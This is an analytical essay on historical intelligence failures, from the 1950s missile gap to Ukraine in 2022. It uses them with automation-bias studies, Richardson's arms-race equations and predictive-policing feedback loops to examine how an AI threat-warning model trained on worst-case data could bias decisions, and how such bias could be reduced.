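In the late 1950s American analysts knew that the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that could reach the United States. They had very little evidence of how many it had deployed, so they forecast how many it would probably build. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records the forecasts American agencies made a year earlier. The last two rows of the table come from a September 1961 estimate, the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

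| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBMs ready in 1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The gap was in America's favour. Historians now think the real number in 1961 was a handful, so even the joint estimate was probably too high.

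The agencies changed their minds because they had new evidence of where the missiles were. Much of it came from early spy satellites, though the US government has blacked out most of the description. The evidence showed that several suspected missile sites contained no missiles. According to a memorandum from earlier that month, also published by the Office of the Historian, analysts had based the older figures on the assumption that a state able to build ICBMs would soon build a lot of them. Soviet leaders had instead decided to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design, while their propaganda suggested a large force.

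The analysts didn't exaggerate everything. Their estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe, hardly changed when the new evidence arrived. They went badly wrong about the weapon for which they had the least evidence, as one would expect if they were relying mostly on a prior assumption.

The Air Force's intelligence chief stuck to a higher figure. He argued that the first Soviet ICBM had performed well in tests, so the Soviet Union had probably deployed it in large numbers. But his service also ran most of America's bombers and missiles and stood to gain from a high estimate.

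The agencies corrected the count but didn't reconsider what Soviet leaders wanted. In the September estimate, they still believed that Moscow was aiming for several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable. The Soviet Union did have more than a thousand by 1970. But the United States had built about a thousand by then too, and we can't tell from the totals alone how much of the Soviet build-up was a response to the American one.

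A year after overestimating Soviet missiles, American analysts made the opposite kind of mistake. In 1962 they judged that the Soviet Union would not place missiles in Cuba, according to War on the Rocks. A general tendency to assume the worst can't explain both errors.

### Iraq's missing weapons

After the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than Western intelligence agencies had realised, and the agencies didn't want to underestimate it again.

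By 2002 US intelligence analysts had reports that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes that might be for enriching uranium, records of old chemical weapons that Iraq couldn't account for, and a defector's story about mobile laboratories for biological weapons. Each had an innocent explanation. The tubes could have been for artillery rockets, as specialists in the US Energy Department argued. The missing weapons could have been destroyed without proper records, and the defector could have been lying.

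US intelligence analysts generally assumed that Iraq was hiding something, since it had done so before. In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, they stated confidently that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, according to The American Interest (2007). The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found neither stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme.

The assumption that Iraq was good at hiding weapons made it very hard for Iraq to prove it had none. An inspection that finds nothing is evidence of disarmament only if inspectors would probably have found any weapons that were there, so someone who expects every weapon to be well hidden learns almost nothing from an empty warehouse. Iraq also had a reason to behave suspiciously even without the weapons. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an American interrogator that he had worried about revealing Iraq's weakness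 to Iran.

The American Interest reports that the political scientist Richard Betts thought the estimate, though wrong, was the right one to make on the evidence available. This is a reasonable defence of the conclusion that Iraq had weapons, since most governments that looked at the question, including some that opposed the war, suspected that it had kept some. It is a much weaker defence of the analysts' confidence, because they could have said that Iraq probably had weapons while admitting how little recent evidence they had. The estimate also wasn't the only cause of the war, since the Bush administration had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam.

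The pressure on analysts changes direction with each failure. In 2001 critics blamed American intelligence for missing the September 11 attacks, and within three years they were blaming it for reporting weapons in Iraq that didn't exist. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this "accountability ping-pong". An agency that adjusts its assumptions after every scandal will tend to guard against the previous error. If developers chose training data this way, they would add more examples of attacks after a miss and more examples of military exercises that ended peacefully after a false alarm, regardless of how often attacks actually occur.

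### Why strong signs didn't persuade Stalin

By June 1941 Germany had moved about three million soldiers to the Soviet border. Soviet agents in Berlin and Tokyo reported that an attack was coming, German aircraft flew over Soviet territory taking photographs, and the British government sent warnings.

Joseph Stalin had an explanation for each of these signs. He thought Hitler would not start a second war before defeating Britain, so he concluded that the troops were there to pressure him before some new demand. He dismissed British warnings because he suspected that Britain was trying to drag him into its war. German officers reinforced his view by spreading the story that the troops were preparing to invade England. Fuller notes that many Soviet leaders also doubted that Germany could defeat the Soviet Union with the quick campaign that had worked against France.

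Stalin also feared that Soviet preparations might provoke the Germans. Late on 21 June his commanders ordered troops near the border to be ready, but told them not to respond to provocations. Germany attacked a few hours later, and the Soviet air force lost more than a thousand aircraft on the first day, most of them on the ground.

Stalin was an exceptionally suspicious ruler who expected the worst of Britain and of his own spies, yet he failed to anticipate Germany's invasion in 1941. A general readiness to see enemies therefore doesn't prevent missed threats. His worry about provoking Germany would have been sensible if Germany had been a frightened state, but Germany was expansionist, so the worry only delayed his defences.

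### Israel in 1973

In early October 1973, Egypt massed troops and bridging equipment along the Suez Canal, Syria moved tanks toward the Golan Heights, and the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of both countries. Israeli intelligence saw these signs but, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), gave them less weight than a preconception, known in Hebrew as the *conceptzia*, that ruled out an attack.

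The preconception was that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The analysts therefore took the Egyptian build-up for an annual exercise. They thought the Syrians feared an Israeli attack, because Israel had shot down a dozen Syrian jets in September. On 5 October, the day before the war, military intelligence still rated the chance of an attack as low.

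The analysts were right that Egypt lacked the means to defeat Israel. But President Anwar Sadat aimed only to cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of land and force a new negotiation. He could do that under cover of anti-aircraft missiles on his own side of the canal.

They also interpreted the Syrian deployment much as Sanderson might have done, by asking what Syria had to fear from Israel. It was a good question, and in September their answer may have been correct. But the answer became dangerous when nothing the Syrians did could change it, because the Israeli analysts could explain away Syrian tanks just as Crowe could explain away German good conduct.

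If the analysts had started with a higher estimate of the probability of attack that autumn, even for bad reasons, Israel would probably have mobilised earlier and lost fewer soldiers. This is the best historical argument for training on worst-case data. A model trained mostly on attacks would have been unlikely to classify so many unusual signs at once as an annual exercise.

### The same troops and two conclusions

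Western governments largely agreed about what Russia had placed around Ukraine in the winter of 2021–22. It had well over 100,000 troops there, along with tanks and landing ships, and by late January American officials were reporting that it had moved blood supplies close to the border. The governments disagreed about whether President Putin meant to use these forces.

American and British officials warned publicly that Putin planned to invade Ukraine. French and German officials were more doubtful, and Ukraine's president complained that the warnings were causing panic. France's top general, Thierry Burkhard, said afterwards that French analysts had expected conquering Ukraine to bring Russia enormous losses and thought it had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began on 24 February 2022.

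Specialists on the security dilemma were unsure too. In an essay apparently drafted before the invasion and published in the volume by Immerman and colleagues, Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler described mutual distrust between Russia and NATO as spiralling and hoped that a major war was unlikely. Distrust had grown on both sides, but restraint by Ukraine's supporters was not enough to prevent an attack.

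The Americans had better evidence of Russia's plans, so greater suspicion doesn't fully explain their success. Many of them also made a large mistake in expecting Kyiv to fall within days. The French judged more accurately how hard the war would be for Russia, but they wrongly thought Putin had made the same calculation.

Stalin's advisers, the Israelis and the French each had good reason to think an attack would be a bad idea for the attacker, but they gave that reasoning too much weight. States do start wars on foolish assumptions. Fuller calls Japan's theory of how it would win against the United States in 1941 "utterly bizarre". A warning model that estimated intent by calculating whether an attack would benefit the attacker could make this mistake repeatedly.

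### Agencies and the things they count

In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo compared how leaders and intelligence agencies judged an adversary's intentions in three periods: Britain facing Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and the United States facing the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. Leaders relied heavily on their existing theories and on personal impressions, such as those Reagan formed in his meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev. Intelligence agencies inferred intent mainly from military indicators, such as the size and type of the adversary's forces, because they had the staff and equipment to collect and count them.

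Yarhi-Milo's finding helps to explain the missile gap, in which a large predicted force seemed to imply an aggressive purpose. The KGB's analysts made the same inference from VRYAN's score. The finding also fits Israel's failure to foresee the 1973 war, although in that case analysts underestimated the threat. They saw that Egypt lacked long-range aircraft and concluded that it didn't want a war.

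So the habit makes an agency slow to notice when a rival's purpose changes but its forces don't, which doesn't always make the agency more suspicious. Gorbachev's aims changed before the Soviet army shrank, and Sadat decided to fight before he had the aircraft that Israel was watching for.

A model trained on intelligence files would probably reproduce this habit, because the files contain the indicators agencies chose to collect. Three cases can't establish that all agencies work this way, and Yarhi-Milo chose periods in which the adversary's intentions were important and unclear. But she examined internal documents and compared how two groups judged the same adversary, so her evidence is stronger than a collection of well-known blunders.

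### Nobody has kept score

Those blunders prove that errors happen in both directions, and that experienced people can make them even with plenty of evidence. They also refute simple rules, such as the idea that a large enough build-up always means war or that intelligence agencies always exaggerate. Because historians remember these cases for what went wrong, they can't show which error is more common, or whether an agency that expected the worst would do better over fifty years than one that didn't.

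Few better figures exist. Friedman (2014) points out that American intelligence has never systematically measured the accuracy of its estimates, and that studies of famous failures can't support general conclusions about accuracy. Correct judgements also attract much less attention, because no commission of inquiry follows when an analyst correctly judges that an exercise is only an exercise.

Looking only at failures can also make warning seem easier than it is. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws on Betts's proposition that accurate signals are always available before a significant failure. That may well be true, but investigators who work backward from a failure, as the Raven Sentry team worked backward from attacks, can't tell how often the same signals appear in quiet weeks.

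A simple success rate wouldn't help much, as shown by a story that Betts (1978) takes from another writer in *Analysis, War, and Decision*. A British official who worked in the Foreign Office's research department from 1903 to 1950 reputedly said that colleagues had come to him every year with predictions of war, that he had rejected them each time, and that "I was only wrong twice." He missed both world wars, yet if he made one forecast a year, he was right about 96 per cent of the time.

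### What constant alarm costs

In 1978, Betts called assuming the worst a mixed blessing, as he did most of the other reforms that people propose after an intelligence failure. One argument for having an agency assume the worst is that a missed world war does more harm than 45 false alarms.

Assuming the worst is expensive, because a government has to pay for each mobilisation and keep reservists away from their jobs. It can also alarm the rival. Trujillo (2012), in *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?*, summarises Betts's point that if officials treat every threat as serious, all threats start to look equal and officials become less sensitive to the real ones.

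The invented build-ups from earlier show how quickly this could happen. Of the 110 with field hospitals, 98 ended without an attack. If an agency raised the alarm every time it saw field hospitals, there would be a 56 per cent chance that its first five alarms would all be false. The sixth would be as likely to be right as the first, but officials might no longer take it seriously.

Israel may have had this problem in 1973. Its military command thought an attack more likely in May than it did in October, and Israel took costly precautions that spring. No attack came. According to a note in Betts's article, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility as a result and complained that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers. In October he was right but couldn't persuade them. Betts's source was a personal communication from Michael Handel, a scholar who studied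 the war, so the account is plausible but thinly supported. Egypt may also have waited because of the precautions in May, in which case Elazar lost credibility even though the precautions had worked.

The estimate of Iraq's weapons had a longer effect. When American officials warned in late 2021 that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, some European officials remembered what the same intelligence agencies had told them about Iraq nineteen years earlier.

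## Would officials act on a biased assessment, and would the rival's response make it worse?

In 2021, the European officials who remembered Iraq doubted a warning from people. Officials can also doubt a warning from software, and if they always did, its bias would never affect the rival. Writers on military AI more often worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust software too much, but the few experiments with soldiers have found less of it than these writers expect.

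### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the picture obscured. In most rounds, a supposed teammate, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, then gave an answer that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own answer.

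Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of these rounds. But about half of the teammates' answers must have matched the participant's own, so participants who heard a different answer may have changed theirs up to 46 per cent of the time.

Knowledge of AI made a modest difference. Participants with the least background in AI changed their answer after an AI recommendation 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a middling background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and well-informed people strike a better balance. The rates alone are weak evidence for this, because changing an answer was sometimes right.

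People who did badly in practice were also more likely to change their answer when an AI advised them. Those who got every practice round wrong did so over 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. An official judging whether Russia means to attack has had no practice rounds with quick feedback, so she may have little confidence in her own judgement when it differs from the software's estimate.

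In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or under and had attended university. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores, they estimated that when the AI was wrong in easier rounds, a cadet would follow it 8 per cent of the time and a civilian 18 per cent. The cadets may have learned this caution in training, but they also differed from the civilians in other ways and took the test three years later.

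Both groups seemed to reject correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues report that each group rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is probably too high. Their trial count is about what one would expect if they included every easy round with an AI teammate, even those where the AI agreed with the participant. A cadet who was right and kept her answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice.

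The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the teammate as extensively tested, whether it was a person or an AI. That is sensible if the testing was good, but a developer could honestly describe a model as extensively tested when she had tested it only on her own lopsided data.

### Officers who prefer a human source

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting system for *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky adds in *The Effect of Military AI on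 Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that the gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and that the experiments found no evidence of automation bias. He cautions that this is a single study.

It is the best evidence so far that soldiers don't simply obey such systems, but it concerns a different choice. An officer who distrusts a targeting system can avoid a mistaken strike by not firing, but an official who distrusts a warning system may think it safer to act on its warning, because ignoring a true alarm could leave the country unprepared. So she might move a brigade on evidence she would reject for an air strike.

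A survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges gives some support to this distinction. In October 2023, Lushenko (2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*) asked them how much they would trust various AI systems in an imagined war. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.68 for systems that collected intelligence and was significantly lower for systems used in strikes. It averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. These are stated attitudes, and the officers were told how precise each system was. In a real crisis, they might have to infer precision from a figure such as "86 per cent", which looks precise whether or not it is accurate.

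None of these officers and cadets worked with a language model, and the civilian evidence is mixed. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people received a language model's analysis to help them decide whether to accept another AI's predictions about income or reoffending. The analysis did not significantly change how much they relied on the predictions.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a stronger effect when people labelled items with an AI's help. When the AI was wrong and showed its evidence, reasoning and verdict, people's odds of choosing the right label were about half what they were without help. A wrong verdict shown alone had no statistically significant effect. More detail made the Israeli participants more willing to act on the AI's information, and the authors think it also made them more thoughtful. The risk is that a biased model's well-argued report of an enemy preparing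 for war will persuade officials who would have dismissed a score shown alone.

### When an alarm matches a fear

In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. In 2003 two accidents involving Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to faults in the automated system for identifying aircraft and partly to an established practice of defaulting to its automated settings.

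Both the Vincennes and Patriot crews fired, although the Vincennes crew overruled a machine to do so and the Patriot crews went along with one. Perhaps people accept a machine's answer more readily when it confirms a threat they already expect. Two accidents can't establish that, and neither can the aircraft experiments, whose participants had no particular reason to expect an enemy. Researchers could test this by giving officers a frightening briefing, then comparing how often they accept alarms with how often they accept reassurances from the same software.

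Officials would be more likely to defer to the AI under time pressure. The crews had minutes at most, but strategic warning usually leaves officials days or weeks to consult an embassy, an ally or a rival agency. Raven Sentry's analysts similarly checked its warnings against classified sources. These checks help only if they are independent of the alarm. An agency that responds to an alarm by pointing more satellites at the border will find more activity there, including activity that goes on all year.

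Politics can also protect against a biased model, because closing a border reduces trade and mobilising troops loses votes. Leaders who have staked their careers on better relations with the rival will look hard for reasons to doubt an alarm, unlike those who have promised to be tough.

An organisation can defer to software even if none of its staff are inclined to. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures might instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. If a rule required extra patrols after every alert above 80 per cent, the model's bias would directly affect how many patrols went to the border, however sceptical the duty officer was.

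A large enough increase in warnings can also outweigh officials' scepticism. Shereshevsky makes a theoretical argument about targeting, in which human analysts might find a hundred lawful targets a year and an AI system fifty a day. Something similar could happen with warnings. Suppose analysts raise ten alarms a year and officials act on one in five, so they respond twice a year. If software raises a hundred alarms a year and officials act on only one in twenty, they will respond five times a year, even though they are a quarter as likely to act on each alarm.

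### What a prediction leaves undecided

Even an accurate forecast wouldn't settle what officials should do. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that AI therefore makes human judgement in war more important. In their account, as Georgia Tech summarises it, a decision has four parts: data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means working out from the data what is probably true, and judgement means deciding what to do about it given one's goals. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. Unlike businesses, which often have both, armies at war may have neither.

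In the invented example from earlier, the effect of the bias depends on how a government weighs the two possible mistakes. Suppose it thinks that failing to mobilise before an attack would do 20 times as much harm as mobilising for nothing. It should then mobilise whenever the chance of attack is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. Training on equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases raised the estimate for build-ups with field hospitals from 11 to 86 per cent, but the government would mobilise at either figure. The bias changes its decision about the other build-ups, where the estimate rose from 1 to 31 per cent. It would mobilise against all 890 of them, although only 8 led to an attack.

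Mobilising against an attack that isn't coming does more harm if it might provoke the rival. Suppose it does a quarter as much harm as a missed attack. The government should then mobilise only if the probability of attack is above 20 per cent, so the jump in the estimate from 11 to 86 per cent would change its decision. A forecast of attack doesn't include how the rival would react to mobilisation. Somebody has to judge that, and Jervis thought states do it badly.

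The person who makes the judgement may be a developer rather than an official. A developer who sets the level at which the software raises an alarm has already decided how many false alarms to accept for each attack caught. An official who sees only a red light may not know there was a decision to make. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to bring uncertainty, friction within organisations and constant controversy, so they are not promising that the human judgement will be good.

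### How an exaggeration grows

Once one state acts, the other may respond, and the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote two equations that show how far this can escalate. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) connects his thinking to Edward Grey, the foreign secretary who had praised Crowe's memorandum. After the First World War, Grey wrote that "great armaments lead inevitably to war".

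For two states, A and B, the equations are

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is A's level of arms, y is B's, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which these levels change over time (t). The numbers k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. The numbers a and b measure fatigue, meaning how much the burden of a state's own arms holds it back. The terms g and h stand for grievances, which push a state to arm regardless of how many arms the other has. They can be negative if the states are on good terms.

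The race settles at a stable level if ab is greater than kl. Suppose B adds one unit of arms. A eventually adds k/a units in response, and B then adds l/b times that amount, or kl/ab units. If that is less than one unit, each round of responses is smaller than the one before and the additions shrink towards zero, but if it is more than one, the rounds grow and the race has no stable level.

In an invented case, a, b, g and h are 1, and k and l are 0.8. Then ab is 1 and kl is 0.64, and both states settle at 5 units of arms. If biased software makes A's officials treat B's arms as 30 per cent larger than they are, k rises from 0.8 to 1.04. The table compares that case with some others.

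| What goes wrong | A settles at | B settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Each state adds a fixed 0.3 to its grievance | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| A sees B's arms as 30% larger | about 12 | about 11 |
| Each sees the other's arms as 20% larger | 25 | 25 |
| Each sees the other's arms as 30% larger | no stable level | no stable level |

When only A exaggerates, B's arms still more than double, because B is reacting correctly to what A has built. When both exaggerate by 30 per cent, kl is about 1.08 and the race never settles. With these numbers, the race settles only if exaggeration stays below 25 per cent when both states exaggerate equally, or below about 56 per cent when only one does.

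A fixed addition does much less harm because it doesn't grow with the rival's arms. This resembles the earlier distinction between a model that starts with too high an estimate and one that gives too much weight to each sign. If a state's build-up followed the model's score, the first fault would act like a larger g and the second like a larger k. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that overreacting to each new tank is more dangerous than a constant level of suspicion.

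Partly sceptical officials would help. If both states' software exaggerated by 30 per cent and officials removed a third of the exaggeration, the race would settle, but at 25, five times the original level.

The two states might not notice for years whether their race was slowing down or speeding up. Suppose time is measured in years and both states start with 5 units when the software arrives. After four years, each would have about 8 units if both exaggerated by 20 per cent, in which case the race is slowing down, and about 10 if both exaggerated by 30 per cent, in which case it is speeding up. An analyst with imperfect figures could easily confuse the two.

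### What the equations leave out

Richardson described his equations as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think" (quoted in Smith). In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951), he called such a treatment a caricature. By then he had added a term for submissiveness, because a state that arms to intimidate its rival may succeed. The simpler equations lack this term, so they rule out by assumption the success on which the deterrence model relies.

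The equations also leave out why a state wants arms. A frightened B and a greedy B could have the same values of l and h, although A ought to treat them differently. In the model, neither state learns about the other's motives, bargains with it or plans ahead, and neither runs out of money. The equations don't include war either. Richardson thought an accelerating race could end in war, but Smith notes that in principle it could end in bankruptcy instead.

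Smith mentions that three countries can form an unstable group even if every pair among them is stable. If each reacts to each of the others with a strength of 0.6 and has a fatigue of 1, any two of them alone will settle, because 0.6 squared (0.36) is less than 1. With all three together, each reacts to two rivals at a combined strength of 1.2, which is greater than its fatigue, so their arms keep growing.

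The statistical evidence for the equations is weak. Richardson took the rapid growth of military spending before 1914 as support, but spending can grow just as fast if two states respond to their own arms industries or to a third country. Researchers found a fairly stable pattern of action and reaction between India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997, but it seems to have broken down around the time both acquired nuclear weapons. Smith reports that most surveys of this research find only limited evidence for stable equations.

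The example shows that a moderate exaggeration can have a small or an enormous effect, depending on how strongly the two states were already reacting to each other, but it can't predict what would happen between Russia and Poland. Poland closed its border and deployed troops during Zapad-2025, and the exercise still ended without an attack, so whatever the values of k and l were then, one round of precautions wasn't enough to start a war.

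### When the reaction becomes training data

In Richardson's equations k and l are constants, but retraining could raise them. If an analyst labels the rival's mobilisation "attack preparation", the next version of the model will learn from an event that the previous version helped to cause. A language model could learn from the same event without anyone labelling it, because its maker may train the next version on news coverage of the crisis.

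Of the 110 invented build-ups with field hospitals, 12 led to an attack. Suppose the state facing them reinforced its border every time, and a quarter of the 98 harmless rivals mobilised in response. If analysts labelled those cases hostile, the share labelled hostile would rise from 11 per cent to about a third, even though no more rivals had planned an attack.

The share of build-ups labelled hostile would rise further only if the higher estimate led the state to react more strongly. If half of the harmless rivals then mobilised, the share would be about 55 per cent. If the state went on reacting in the same way, about a third of the next thousand build-ups would again be labelled hostile.

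The closest feedback loop researchers have studied is in predictive policing, where software uses crime records to suggest where police should patrol. Kristian Lum and William Isaac examined one such program, PredPol, in *To predict and serve?* (2016), using police data from Oakland, California. Estimated drug use was about the same across racial groups, but the program would have directed police to target Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*.

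Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would record 20 per cent more crime wherever the program sent them, and fed the extra records back into it. Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reports that the program's confidence in its predictions rose by "orders of magnitude". The simulation shows what the program does with skewed records, but not how skewed the records would be in practice. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, from the research group behind the study, says that using the algorithm would have sent police back to communities they were already over-policing.

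*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) proved mathematically why such loops occur. In a simplified example, two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police have recorded six crimes in one and four in the other. Every day they patrol the district with more recorded crimes and record one more there. After 100 days the totals are 106 and 4, so the first district seems to have 96 per cent of the crime.

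Now suppose residents of each district also report a crime every second day. The totals become 156 and 54, so the first district has 74 per cent of the total. That is closer to the true 50 per cent, but still less accurate than the 60 per cent in the original records. Ensign and colleagues likewise found that reports from residents weaken the loop without removing it. The loop disappeared when they changed how crimes discovered by the police entered the program.

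A warning agency could make the same mistake by watching most closely the border that its software has already flagged. An undetected drug sale leaves no record, but an invasion is hard to miss, so closer watching can't inflate the count of actual attacks in the same way. It could inflate the count of events with vaguer labels, such as "attack preparation, not carried out". Police also record crimes every day, whereas serious military build-ups are rare, so a warning model would receive new examples slowly and analysts would have more time to question each one.

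The military loop could be worse in one respect, because troops sent to a border can make the rival mobilise when it otherwise wouldn't have, whereas the simulated patrols changed only how much crime the police recorded, not how much people committed. The record of the mobilisation would be accurate, so an auditor who checked it against satellite images would find nothing wrong. To see that her own side may have prompted it, she would also need to know what that side had done the week before, which American officials in the 1980s often couldn't reconstruct.

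### What can stop the loop

Fatigue stops some races without anyone intending it. In the case where both states exaggerate by 30 per cent, raising the fatigue terms a and b from 1 to 1.1 makes the race settle at about 17 units each. A mobilisation wears states down much sooner than an arms programme does, but they may keep it up for a long time if both believe that war is close.

Reassurance works best early. Suppose that in the same unstable case the two states settle their grievances so completely that g and h fall from 1 to −0.3. They will start to disarm if each has fewer than 7.5 units of arms at the time. Above that level, their arms will keep growing because each side's reaction to the other's arms outweighs the goodwill. Kydd's remedy of risky restraint also depends on the rival learning from it, which would be harder if the rival's software discounted a withdrawal or had no examples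 of one in its training data.

Independent sources can correct either government's assessment. An ambassador may know that the rival's mobilisation began two days after her own government's. Foreign inspectors may see that the troops have brought only enough ammunition for a week of training. Such reports help only if the threat-assessment model hasn't already processed them and officials give them some weight against its estimate.

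Finally, a leader can decline to respond, as Leonard Perroots advised during Able Archer 83. If the other side had been about to attack, as Israel's enemies were in October 1973, his side would have lost its time to prepare by following that advice.

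## How could the bias be reduced without missing real attacks?

Missing an attack usually does much more harm than preparing for one that never comes. Israel, for example, mobilised too late in October 1973, and a needless mobilisation would have harmed it far less than the surprise did. A defender of worst-case data could therefore justify a model that exaggerates danger as insurance against a missed attack.

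Defenders of the bias are right that missing an attack could be disastrous, but a government can prepare for an attack it considers unlikely. It should account for the potential harm in deciding when to act, without raising its estimate of how likely an attack is.

### The threshold for action

Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, C_false the harm done by acting when no attack is coming, and C_miss the harm done by failing to act before one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Acting is the better choice when

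*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, precautions are justified when the probability of attack is above about 5 per cent, the threshold given earlier. The correct estimate for a build-up with field hospitals is 11 per cent, which is high enough to justify precautions without being inflated.

A rival's reaction can make false alarms more harmful. Suppose a needless mobilisation does 1 unit of harm and a missed attack does 20, but mobilising also has a 15 per cent chance of provoking a war as bad as the missed attack. A needless mobilisation then does 1 + 0.15 × 20, or 4 units of harm on average. A missed attack is only 5 times as harmful as that, so the probability of attack needed to justify mobilising rises to about 17 per cent, and 11 per cent is no longer enough.

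A model trained with quiet days as its harmless cases would still put the chance of attack at 55 per cent, and a government that trusted it would mobilise. The government would be counting caution twice, once in its threshold for mobilising and again in the probability. Because the model overstates the odds tenfold, the government would act as if a miss did 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, although its officials had settled on 5 times.

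This conclusion depends on the rival reacting strongly. If mobilising had only a 5 per cent chance of provoking war, the threshold would be about 9 per cent, and both the correct estimate and the biased one would justify mobilising.

Different precautions also need different thresholds. Moving aircraft away from exposed airfields may do only a hundredth as much harm as it could prevent, so it makes sense at a probability of about 1 per cent. At 11 per cent, a government could disperse its aircraft without calling up reservists. A bias in the probability affects every decision that uses it, so if the government's software reported 55 per cent instead, the government would do both.

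The study of ovarian tumours supports adjusting the threshold instead of the data. But the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which doctors can measure and governments mostly have to guess. The formula also treats the chance of attack as fixed, although mobilising might deter the rival. And an official who hears "11 per cent" may dismiss an attack as unlikely and do nothing. Agreeing beforehand which precautions to take at each probability would make that less likely, provided that the precautions aren't triggered automatically.

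### Better examples

The threshold is only useful if the probability is roughly right, and that requires data on the cases that warning archives tend to omit. Balakrishnan and colleagues propose a standard record of each conflict, covering the conditions beforehand, the trends, the trigger and the tipping point, which they define as a move towards serious instability. Their list has no entry for the moment when a crisis begins to subside. Adding one would help a model learn what backing down looks like.

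Training a model on too many peaceful cases could make it miss real attacks. In December 1983 a panel serving the US director of central intelligence reviewed failed American intelligence estimates and found that each had involved a break with the past and an outcome that seemed unlikely. It blamed "status quo bias", among other habits. The panel studied only failures, so it couldn't tell how often betting on the status quo had been right, but a model trained mostly on military exercises could pick up the same habit. Adding harmless examples to a language model's training also doesn't reliably reduce bias, since in some experiments clean data strengthened a harmful influence.

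The peaceful cases in the training data should resemble the attacks. For each attack, a developer could look for exercises by the same army, of similar size and at a similar distance from the border, so that the model can't tell the two apart from troop movements alone. But she mustn't match the cases on the warning signs. If she paired every attack that had field hospitals with an exercise that had them too, they would be equally common in both groups, and the model would learn to give them no weight. The evidence for choosing comparison cases this way comes from medicine, where researchers can find thousands of similar patients, but an agency may find only two or three comparable exercises for each attack.

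Each file also needs several labels. One could record what the troops did, another whether an attack followed, and others what different analysts thought the state was trying to do. A file on Germany's colonies would then contain both Crowe's explanation and Sanderson's. If three out of five analysts thought a build-up was preparation for an attack, the developer could train the model to give that explanation a 60 per cent probability instead of simply answering "hostile".

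Agencies easily lose the minority view. The American intelligence officer responsible for warning objected to a draft of the August 1984 estimate that dismissed Soviet fears. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, procedure didn't allow him to comment in the estimate itself, so he sent its drafter a memorandum. A developer who trained a model on finished estimates would never see his objection. Even when the files include several opinions, analysts who trained in the same office may all make the same mistake, and their agreement will make the label look more reliable than it is.

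Labels about purpose should rest on what people could have known at the time. Someone who knows that war began in 1914 will probably label a German act of 1905 as preparation for it. So the developer should date each piece of evidence, ask labellers to judge the case only from the evidence available on a given day, and record the outcome separately.

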